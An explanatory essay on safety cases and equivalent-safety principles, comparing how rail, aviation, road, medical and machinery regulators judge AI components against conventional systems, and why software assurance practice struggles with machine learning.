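# Showing that AI systems are as safe as conventional systems: safety cases and the evidence behind them

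## What a safety case is and how conventional systems earn one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since the 1960s, and offshore oil companies, railways and defence contractors adopted them later. More recently, engineers have begun writing them for systems that contain artificial intelligence, such as driverless cars. Such a system usually takes over a job that a conventional system (one without machine learning) or a person already does, so its safety can be compared with that of whatever it replaces.

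A circular saw whose blade sticks up through a workbench can illustrate the basic terms. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a spinning blade within reach of the operator's fingers. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety function is one whose failure can directly raise the risk of harm. On the saw, that might be a guard that stops the blade when a hand comes near. The operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work safely. For the saw, it might be an indoor workshop with lighting above a certain brightness and wooden panels up to a certain thickness. The safety case doesn't cover use outside those conditions, such as on a building site at dusk.

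The word "acceptably" in the definition is hard to interpret. A saw in use always carries some risk. British practice relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice in money or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, as *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) explains. Other countries and sectors define acceptable risk differently.

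People also use the phrase loosely, to mean either the argument or the documents that contain it. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines the case as the argument together with all its evidence, and the "safety case report" as a summary of the case at a given stage of the project. Even the summaries can be long. Sujan and colleagues found that safety reports in the petrochemical industry often run to several hundred pages.

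### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a claim as an assertion that can be shown to be true with appropriate confidence. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, writing for KAN, Germany's commission for workplace safety and standardisation, explain that each reasoning step supports a claim with premises, which must then be supported as claims themselves, until all the lowest-level claims are supported directly by evidence.

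Suppose a manufacturer fits its saw with a hand guard that consists of a sensor and a fast brake. The top claim is that the guard keeps the risk of cuts from the blade acceptably low. To support it, the engineers list the ways the guard could fail. The sensor might miss a hand, or detect it too late for the brake to prevent a cut. A broken wire might disable the guard without anyone noticing. The operator might get annoyed by false alarms and switch it off. For each failure, the engineers make a sub-claim that it won't happen often enough to matter. Each sub-claim needs its own kind of evidence: trials with many different hands for the sensor, timing measurements for the brake, results from tests in which engineers cut the wires on purpose, and observations of how people use the saw.

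The claim about timing depends on how far a hand travels before the blade stops. If the hand approaches at speed *v*, and the guard needs time *t* to sense it and stop the blade, the hand travels a distance *d* = *v* × *t*, so the sensor has to detect it at least that far from the blade. The trade magazine Furniture Production reported a hand speed of 2 metres per second, typical of reflexes and slips, among the certification conditions for a real saw of this type. If *t* is a tenth of a second (a number invented for illustration), *d* is 20 centimetres. The manufacturer then needs measurements showing that *t* stays under a tenth of a second, with a worn brake as well as a new one. The argument also assumes that no hand arrives faster than 2 metres per second, and the manufacturer should state that assumption in the safety case.

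In prose such a case soon becomes hard to follow, so engineers draw it as a tree. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, mention two notations in frequent use: Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). GSN came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now maintains it, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains six core elements. For the saw they might look like this:

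| GSN element | Shape | In the saw's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | "The hand guard keeps the risk of cuts from the blade acceptably low" |
| Strategy (the reasoning step) | Parallelogram | Argument over each way in which the guard could fail |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | Report of stopping-time measurements |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Operational design domain of this saw model |
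| Assumption | Oval with an "A" | "No hand approaches faster than 2 metres per second" |
| Justification | Oval with a "J" | "Past accident reports support this list of failures" |

Solid-headed arrows run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. Each goal must be a full sentence, so that it can be true or false, and no goal may support itself, even indirectly.

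An arrow between goals means that if all the sub-goals are true, they are enough to make the parent goal true. A good reviewer challenges that inference. For example, a colleague might reach in from the far side of the table to take the finished piece. If the engineers tested the sensor only with hands from the operator's side, all four sub-claims may look well supported while the top claim is false. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater.

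CAE does the same job with fewer kinds of box. The goals become claims, the strategy of going through the failures becomes an argument, and the measurement report is evidence. The author can put the assumption about hand speed into the wording of the argument. The choice of notation matters less than the amount of literature on it suggests. ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on a particular one, and SCSC says openly that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to show that the argument is true.

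### Where safety cases came from, and who writes them

Safety case requirements have mostly followed accidents. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and, with them, the requirement for a safety case. The chemical industry faced a similar requirement after an explosion killed 28 people at Flixborough, England, in 1974 and a disaster struck Seveso, Italy, two years later. From 1984, British manufacturers with dangerous substances on site had to prepare a written safety report (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). The offshore oil industry followed only after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018,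 *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

Both accidents and privatisation contributed to the adoption of safety cases on the railways. Regulations of 1994 required them just as the government was splitting the single national operator into many companies that would have to share the same tracks. In 1996, the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment, according to Sujan and colleagues.

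A change in what regulators asked for was behind all this. A prescriptive rule specifies the precaution to take. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1965 regulation on power presses, under which nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting rule specifies only the result, like the Factories Act of 1961: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The owner has to work out which parts count as dangerous and how to fence them. Under such a rule, somebody has to explain why the chosen fence is good enough, and that explanation is more or less a safety case.

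The operator or manufacturer writes the safety case, on the principle that whoever creates a risk must manage it, and because nobody else knows the plant as well. Other people then look for flaws in it. In the nuclear industry, the arrangements that inspectors examine under ONR's *LC 14* (2026) include peer review and, for work with greater potential for harm, sometimes an assessment by people independent of both the team that wrote the case and the team that runs the plant. Managers have to approve the documents before the activity starts. The regulator can challenge the case and stop the activity if the case is seriously deficient. In the regimes that Wilkinson describes, it is an offence to run a facility in any way that departs from the accepted safety case. People disagree about whether this process makes anything safer, and some accident investigators have dismissed particular cases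 as paperwork.

### How conventional software earns confidence

A conventional saw would probably never have a document called a safety case. Wolny and colleagues describe safety cases as the exception in machinery manufacturing. The two most important standards here, IEC 61508 (a general standard for electronic safety systems) and ISO 13849 (for the control systems of machines), do not use them. Regulators also do not require them for the airborne side of civil aviation, which has an extremely low accident rate. These fields rely on an unstated argument that a product is safe enough because the engineers did what the standard requires and long experience supports the standard.

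The work starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and rate each item for likelihood and severity. One scheme in IEC 61508 has six grades of likelihood, from "frequent" to "incredible", and four of severity, from minor injuries to multiple deaths. Each combination falls into one of four classes, from unacceptable in any circumstances to acceptable as it stands.

Engineers derive requirements from the hazards, and more detailed requirements from those. Say the saw's sensor measures electrical capacitance, which changes when a hand is close. "The blade must not cut a hand" becomes "the blade stops within a tenth of a second", which becomes "the program reads the sensor every five milliseconds and triggers the brake when the reading passes a fixed threshold". Engineers keep these links traceable, so they can start from any hazard and find the lines of code that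 deal with it, or start from a line of code and find out why it exists. The minimum evidence for a case in MOD's guidance includes proof that the detailed requirements are together sufficient to meet the ones above them.

The more risk the guard has to remove, the more reliable it must be. Standards express the required reliability as an integrity level. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest), and ISO 13849 has five performance levels (PL a to e, with e the strictest). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to act. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a sensor maker's guide to the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1, gives the ranges for that standard.

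| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508, frequent or continuous use | IEC 61508, rare use: chance of failure each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | none | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

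The last column is for functions that have to act once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown. There an hourly rate is less useful than the chance that the function fails when someone finally needs it. (The revised ISO 13849-1 speaks of the "average frequency" of a dangerous failure where the older edition had its "probability". DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, says that nothing technical has changed.)

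For sliding table saws the usual requirement has been PL c, according to Furniture Production. At PL c, a guard running day and night would fail dangerously once in roughly 40 to 110 years. A thousand saws, each running 2,000 hours a year, would together run for two million hours and have between two and six dangerous failures every year. Most of these would hurt nobody, because a failed guard leads to injury only if someone's hand gets too close to the blade before anyone notices the fault.

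A performance level (PL) depends on more than the failure rate. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list other factors, including how the circuit is laid out, how many of its own faults it can detect, and whether a single cause could disable two channels at once. Engineers therefore cannot determine a PL from a SIL alone, even where the bands in the table match.

The table is hard to apply to software. Relays stick and chips burn out at rates that engineers can estimate from experience. A program doesn't wear out, but fails whenever an input triggers a mistake in it, and no catalogue lists how often that will happen. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how people develop the software, with stricter measures at higher levels: quality control, reviews, failure analysis and more thorough testing.

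Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is one of the stricter kinds of software testing. Suppose the saw's program contains the rule "if a hand is near, or the self-test has failed, stop the blade". Ordinary branch testing needs one run in which the blade stops and one in which it does not. MC/DC also requires testers to show that each condition can change the result by itself, so they must try a nearby hand with a healthy self-test, a failed self-test with no hand nearby, and a healthy self-test with no hand nearby. These tests show that both conditions affect the result, but they don't measure a failure rate. Engineers rely largely on judgement to get from "the developers used the SIL 2 measures" to "this software is good enough for a SIL 2 function", which matters when people treat conventional software as the standard that AI has to meet.

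### What changes when the system learns

If a camera and a neural network replace the capacitance sensor, the developers collect a large number of pictures, people mark the hands in them, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the marks. The behaviour comes from the data, so no line of code defines a hand in a way that an engineer could trace back to a requirement. Testers learn very little from covering every branch of the program, because nearly every picture goes through the same arithmetic. The network can also miss a hand in a brown glove against brown wood while working as built. Engineers call this kind of hazardous limit a performance insufficiency.

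A saw like this has been on sale since May 2022. IFA (2024), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, examined it at the request of the insurer for the wood and metal trades. When the software detects a hand in the danger zone, the blade drops below the table within a fraction of a second. Each time the machine starts, the blade will not turn until the system has recognised both of the operator's hands. IFA's testers varied skin colour, dirt, tattoos, lighting and the position of the hands.

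The saw passed its type examination, but only with the camera classed as an "assistance system". The camera could have counted as a protective device only with proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA concluded that nobody can prove this for machine learning. The ordinary blade guard therefore has to stay on.

Operators often fail to adjust the ordinary guard properly, and serious hand injuries still happen. The insurer counted 177 accidents on table saws in German trade and industry between 2014 and 2017. No one requires the guard to protect all hands in every work situation. The camera might prevent more injuries than the guard does, but a successful type examination does not show whether it would. Can a component that learned its behaviour be as safe as the conventional one it would replace, and how would anyone know?

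## What equivalent safety means in different sectors

The answer depends partly on what the new system is compared with. The comparator can be a particular machine, a kind of human operator, a written rule or a number, and the choice largely determines how much a manufacturer has to prove. IFA's test for the saw's camera was to recognise every hand, which is much harder than preventing as many injuries as the ordinary guard does.

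### Four general principles

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing system that does the same job. Designers can therefore accept a little more risk from the doors, for example, in exchange for fewer collisions.

ALARP, the British principle from the previous section, compares the new system with a slightly safer and more expensive version of itself, not with the existing system. Some risks are too high to accept whatever the benefit, and others are so low that regulators don't usually ask for more. Between these levels, the operator may stop making improvements when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and there is still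 no agreed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a German principle, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. Engineers usually assume that a person is exposed to up to twenty technical systems, so each system may add a twentieth of that rate, or 10⁻⁵.

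The fourth principle, positive risk balance, comes from the debate about driverless cars. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that approving such cars is justifiable only if they cause less harm overall than human drivers do. The principle resembles GAMAB, but it requires an improvement and uses human drivers as the baseline.

The four principles can lead to different verdicts on the same system. In an invented example, four passengers a year die on a fleet of shuttle buses with human drivers, and replacing it with a driverless fleet would reduce that to three. The new fleet passes GAMAB and has a positive risk balance. But if 200,000 passengers share the risk equally, each has a 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of dying in a year, which is over the MEM limit, as the old fleet was. And if a £1 million sensor would prevent one of the three deaths each year, leaving it out would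 probably fail ALARP too, since British government appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2 million.

These principles also require different evidence. GAMAB and positive risk balance require accident rates for both the old and new systems. MEM requires only the new system's risk and how much time people spend exposed to it. ALARP requires a list of possible improvements and the cost of each.

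### Railways and aircraft

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) makes comparison part of a formal procedure for assessing changes to railways in the European Union. The proposer of a change first decides whether it is significant, taking into account how novel and complex it is and how bad a failure could be. If the change is significant, the proposer can show that a hazard is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

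The similar system, or reference system, must have proved acceptably safe in use and must be one that would still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. Where the two differ, the proposer must show that the new system reaches "at least the same safety level".

If a camera and a neural network watch the track in place of a train driver, the function is the same but the interfaces are very different, so the driver may not qualify as a reference system. Recognised codes of practice for machine learning on railways are scarce, which leaves explicit estimation. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least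 one, the target is at most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. The regulation applies these targets to technical systems and explicitly excludes human operators from that term, so an engineer who sets out to match a human driver may have to meet a target that doesn't apply to drivers.

The proposer may instead use a less demanding target if it first shows that the target would maintain the country's existing level of safety. An independent assessment body examines the work, but it may not dictate which of the three methods the proposer uses. The proposer then declares that the risks are under control, and must give written reasons for rejecting any of the assessor's conclusions.

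In aviation, the standard for comparison is usually a rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve an aircraft that does not meet a particular airworthiness requirement if other features compensate by providing an "equivalent level of safety". Suppose a rule requires a mechanical backup gauge and the manufacturer wants to use a second screen instead. The manufacturer has to work out what the gauge protects against, such as a total loss of electrical power. It then has to show that the screen, perhaps with its own battery, protects against that equally well, but it does not have to compare accident rates.

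When a design is so novel that no adequate rule exists, the FAA writes special conditions, which must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations. Neural networks seem more likely to take this route. It is also harder to apply, because much of the confidence in conventional aircraft software comes from the process used to develop it, and regulators are still working out a counterpart for machine learning, called learning assurance.

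### Road vehicles

Road vehicle law compares the machine with a human driver more directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the state of the art and the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles. The regulation therefore uses two different comparators, since a manually driven vehicle may have a careless driver.

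A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The invented driverless buses, with three deaths in 10 million hours, would have three times that rate. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is no unreasonable risk. The railway target is also 10⁻⁷, but it applies to failures of a function, whether or not anyone dies.

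Alongside this comparison, the regulation contains specific tests of driving. If another road user who has been visible long enough cuts in, most vehicles must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2.

Here *v* is the closing speed, *β* is the maximum braking (6 metres per second squared), *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds the vehicle needs to start braking, and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the formula gives 1.64 seconds. The same regulation's rules on turning allow other drivers 1.5 seconds to react. The vehicle therefore has to react to sudden cut-ins in far less time than the regulation allows a human driver.

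The regulation has been in force since 2022, but the special scheme for these vehicles limits registrations to 1,500 per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting that cap in March 2026, for automated valet parking only. The amendment does not change the general comparison with manual driving. For valet parking, it adds an absolute requirement that the car avoid hitting anything crossing or standing in its path, which is perhaps realistic at no more than 30 km/h.

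In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported. One of the two instruments is a global technical regulation, which countries carry into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, a group that does not include the United States or China. Regulation 185 was still a draft in early December 2026. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

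Japan's representative told the forum that both instruments depend more on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no approach is presumed better than the others. One company might build a mathematical model of a careful driver's reactions, while another might list what careful drivers do and test for each item.

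Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport (2026) published ten draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* on 17 June. They set the standard at "equivalent", the lowest the act permits. The transport secretary will decide whether a vehicle meets it. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* schedules the necessary secondary legislation for the second half of 2027.

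The draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and do not specify an accident rate. The department considered a numerical target but rejected it, at least for now, because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash figures would also arrive too late for the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons, but the department also needs to justify its assumption that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. A car could pass every behavioural test and still crash in situations that the examiners never thought to test.

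China plans a mandatory national standard for automated driving. In June 2026 the draft was finished and going through approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), a report on the state portal China.org.cn. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes the standard as building on the UN's global regulation, with more detailed requirements for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions. Li Jun of Tsinghua University said in 新浪汽车's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026) that the standard is planned to start in July 2027.

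### Medical devices and machinery

In the United States, makers can market many medical devices once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, which requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. That device can then become a predicate for others.

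A program that marks suspected tumours on X-rays does part of a radiologist's job, but its maker may only need to compare it with an earlier program. If the earlier program was mediocre, equivalence to it is weak evidence of safety. Small losses can also accumulate. In a hypothetical case where the first program finds 90% of tumours, and each of five successors counts as equivalent while finding two percentage points fewer than the one before, the last finds 80%. The FDA has no universal margin of this kind, and many new devices are better than the earlier devices they are compared with. The European railway rule limits such drift by requiring that the reference system would still qualify for approval today.

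Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, machines must meet essential health and safety requirements. The regulation doesn't use a comparator in this sense, but presumes that a machine built to the relevant harmonised standards meets those requirements. Wolny and colleagues object that neither this regulation nor the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, justifies treating a system that meets its requirements as safe.

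The Machinery Regulation always requires a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to assess products) to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny and colleagues take this to cover only systems that go on learning in use, which would exclude a network whose training ended in the factory. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) applies it more broadly, to safety components that use machine learning methods, though it notes that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Even on the narrower reading, a system that detects people near a machine may need a notified body if no harmonised standard covers it.

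That also matters under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act classes an AI safety component as high-risk if the law for that sector requires outside assessment. The maker then has further duties on risk management, data and human oversight, and the notified body can examine the training data and sometimes the model itself. Publishing a technical standard could therefore take a person detector out of the high-risk class without changing how many people it misses. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027 for AI in products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

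| Sector | Comparator | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, EU | Similar system proven in use, or a code of practice or risk target | At least the same safety level; for some failures 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per hour | Proposer, after independent assessment |
| Aviation, US | The airworthiness rule that the design does not meet | Equivalent level of safety | FAA |
| Road, EU | Manually driven vehicle in comparable service | No higher overall risk; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indication | National approval authority |
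| Road, UN Regulation 185 (draft) | Competent and careful human driver | At least equivalent | National approval authority |
| Road, Great Britain | Careful and competent human drivers | At least equivalent, and safer roads overall | Transport secretary |
| Road, China (planned) | Builds on the UN global regulation | Safety baselines for each level of automation | Industry ministry |
| Medicine, US | Earlier device with the same intended use | As safe and effective | FDA |
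| Machinery, EU | None; essential requirements, often through standards | Conformity with the requirements | Manufacturer or notified body |

### Which driver, and whose risk

The average driver is a much easier benchmark to beat than the sober, attentive driver. Imagine that drivers have 100 crashes per 100 million kilometres, and that drunk or distracted people do 5% of the driving but have 40 of the crashes. Sober, attentive drivers then have 60 crashes in 95 million kilometres, or about 63 per 100 million. An automated car with 80 crashes per 100 million kilometres would be safer than the average driver but clearly less safe than the sober, attentive ones.

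Before the British act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one.

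The case for a lower standard is that if automated cars are already safer than the people now driving, delaying them means more deaths. But a careful driver could become less safe by switching to an automated car that is only better than average. Careful drivers' safety is also hard to measure. Accident statistics include everyone, and researchers can't simply remove the crashes that involved distraction, because police often don't know when a driver was distracted. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

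Then there is the question of whose risk counts. Suppose automated cars replace human drivers in a city, with these invented results:

| Serious injuries per 100 million km | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 70 | 35 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 15 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Suppose automated cars reduce injuries by 30% overall, but twice as many cyclists are hurt. The cars would still satisfy GAMAB, positive risk balance and the EU's definition, because all three concern overall risk. The EU regulation also forbids a vehicle from prioritizing its occupants' lives over those of people outside it, but that rule covers only what the car does in an emergency, so a car that is bad at detecting bicycles could still comply.

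The British consultation is unclear about whether one group's risk may rise if overall safety improves. Its explanatory text says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but the draft principle itself rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. The draft doesn't specify whether ten extra injured cyclists would be disproportionate to 40 fewer injuries among everyone else.

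Banning the cars would mean 30 more injuries per 100 million kilometres, which is the best argument for looking at the total. But the cyclists never agreed to this trade-off, and most of the benefit goes to people inside the cars. It seems reasonable to require the manufacturer at least to report the results for each group and try to fix the worst ones. A rule that no group may be worse off is harder to defend, because one can always divide people into smaller groups, such as child cyclists or cyclists at night, until some group does worse by chance. Evidence for small groups also takes longer to collect. In this example, cyclists suffer a tenth of the injuries that human drivers cause, so it takes about ten times as much driving to observe 100 injured cyclists as 100 injured people of any kind.

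Whether automated cars count as safer also depends on whether injuries are measured per kilometre or in total. If automated cars have 30% fewer injuries per kilometre but are so convenient that people travel 50% further in them, total injuries rise by 5%. Assessing them against the second aim in the British act, safer roads overall, could reveal this increase, but comparing one car with one driver would not.

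Finally, automated systems can cause harm in ways that their predecessors didn't. A driverless car might stop in front of a fire engine for no reason a human would recognise, and a software update could give thousands of cars the same fault overnight. An overall comparison counts these accidents with the rest. The railway procedure is stricter, because it accepts comparison with a reference system only for the hazards that system covers, and the proposer must deal with any others separately. A hazard-by-hazard comparison can't work for a danger that human drivers never posed, because their rate is zero and no real system can be proved to match it.

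## Why conventional safety arguments do not transfer to machine learning

Whatever comparator applies, the manufacturer needs evidence about its own system. For conventional software, most of that evidence comes from how people specified, wrote and tested the program, and each industry has its own standards for this work. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) reduces these standards to four principles plus one about confidence, together called "4+1". These principles were intended for conventional programs. For each of the four principles, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) identifies a gap that engineers must close before autonomous systems with AI can match the integrity of conventional ones.

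### The 4+1 principles

Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the ways the software can contribute to hazards in the whole system. Some pumps that deliver drugs to patients had a fault called key bounce, in which the software read one key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour might set the pump to 100. Requiring the pump to "work correctly" does little to prevent this. Engineers have to name the specific failure so they can program against it and test for it.

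The specification for a machine learning system that recognises hands is incomplete from the start, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a hand. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that if engineers could define the right output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program instead. The written requirement is only as general as "recognise hands", and the training pictures serve as the detailed specification. If no training picture shows a brown glove, a reviewer won't discover the omission by reading the requirement.

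Under Principle 2, engineers must preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its spoilers and thrust reversers slow the aircraft on the ground but could be catastrophic in the air, so the software kept them locked until landing. The designers had translated "on the ground" into a weight of over 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots had banked the aircraft for a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind, so only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheels slid on the water instead of spinning. The software worked as specified and prevented braking. Two of the 70 people on board died.

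For a neural network, engineers have to translate a target such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour into measurable properties of the model, such as recall, the share of hands it finds. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls choosing these properties and their thresholds non-trivial. Suppose two saw cameras each have a recall of 99%, and the blade stops if the camera finds a hand in any of three successive pictures. The first camera's misses are independent, so it misses a hand in all three pictures with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The second camera finds most hands in every picture but never finds the one hand in a hundred that wears an unusual glove. Despite having the same recall, the second camera is 10,000 times more likely to let the blade cut someone.

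Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software shut down the descent engines too early. The engineers had not adequately tested how it would respond to brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. In a conventional program, one test can stand for many inputs if they all take the same path through the code. A neural network can give very different answers to two nearly identical pictures, so a successful test reveals little about similar cases. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give enough confidence, and finding rare failures would take an impractical amount of testing.

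Principle 4 requires engineers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design introduces. For example, an accelerometer on a Boeing 777 failed in about 2001 and the software switched to a back-up, but after a restart it no longer treated the first accelerometer as faulty. When the back-up also failed, on a flight from Perth in August 2005, the software went back to using the faulty first one and the autopilot began to behave dangerously. The pilot disengaged it and landed safely.

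Engineers can correct an error in a conventional program and work out which other parts of the program the correction affects. If they retrain a neural network to recognise brown gloves, its answers may change for any input, including bare hands that it used to recognise. The effects of the remaining errors are also hard to predict. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites experiments in which small images stuck to traffic signs made an image classifier misread the signs.

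Conventional practice has weaknesses too. Hawkins and colleagues find that existing standards pay little attention to analysing the hazards that a software design creates. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. They blame accidents such as the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes on failures to check that the safety requirements covered every hazard. Machine learning therefore weakens verification, which aircraft engineers do best, without making it any easier to check the requirements themselves. *The Safety of Autonomy* nevertheless maintains that established safety principles still hold for autonomous systems, though the methods need additions or revision. That seems right, since all four principles still make sense for a neural network.

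The "+1" is that engineers need more confidence in software that contributes more to the risk. If the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, the pilots could lose control and have no backup, so its designers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, either a computer or an independent hard-wired system can shut down the reactor, so the software needs less integrity than if it were the only protection.

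### Assurance uncertainty

Even after extensive work on a neural network, engineers may not know how far they can trust their safety argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls this assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence in whether the argument is complete and valid. It differs from the confidence score a network attaches to an answer. A camera can give a wrong answer with a score of 99%, and it can also work perfectly while engineers have very little evidence about it.

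In simplified notation, the paper's condition for an acceptably safe model is

P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*.

*A* stands for the assumptions about the conditions of use, *G* for what the model must guarantee (such as locating a hand to within a few centimetres), and *AC* for the acceptable probability of success. The actual probability of success depends on how often each situation occurs in real use. Nobody knows this exactly, so engineers estimate a failure rate from test samples.

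Suppose the camera misses one bare hand in 1,000 and one gloved hand in 20. If 5% of the test pictures show gloves, the measured failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.35%. In a cold workshop where 30% of hands wear gloves, the rate is about 1.6%, more than four times as high. Testing with ten times as many pictures in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low for the workshop.

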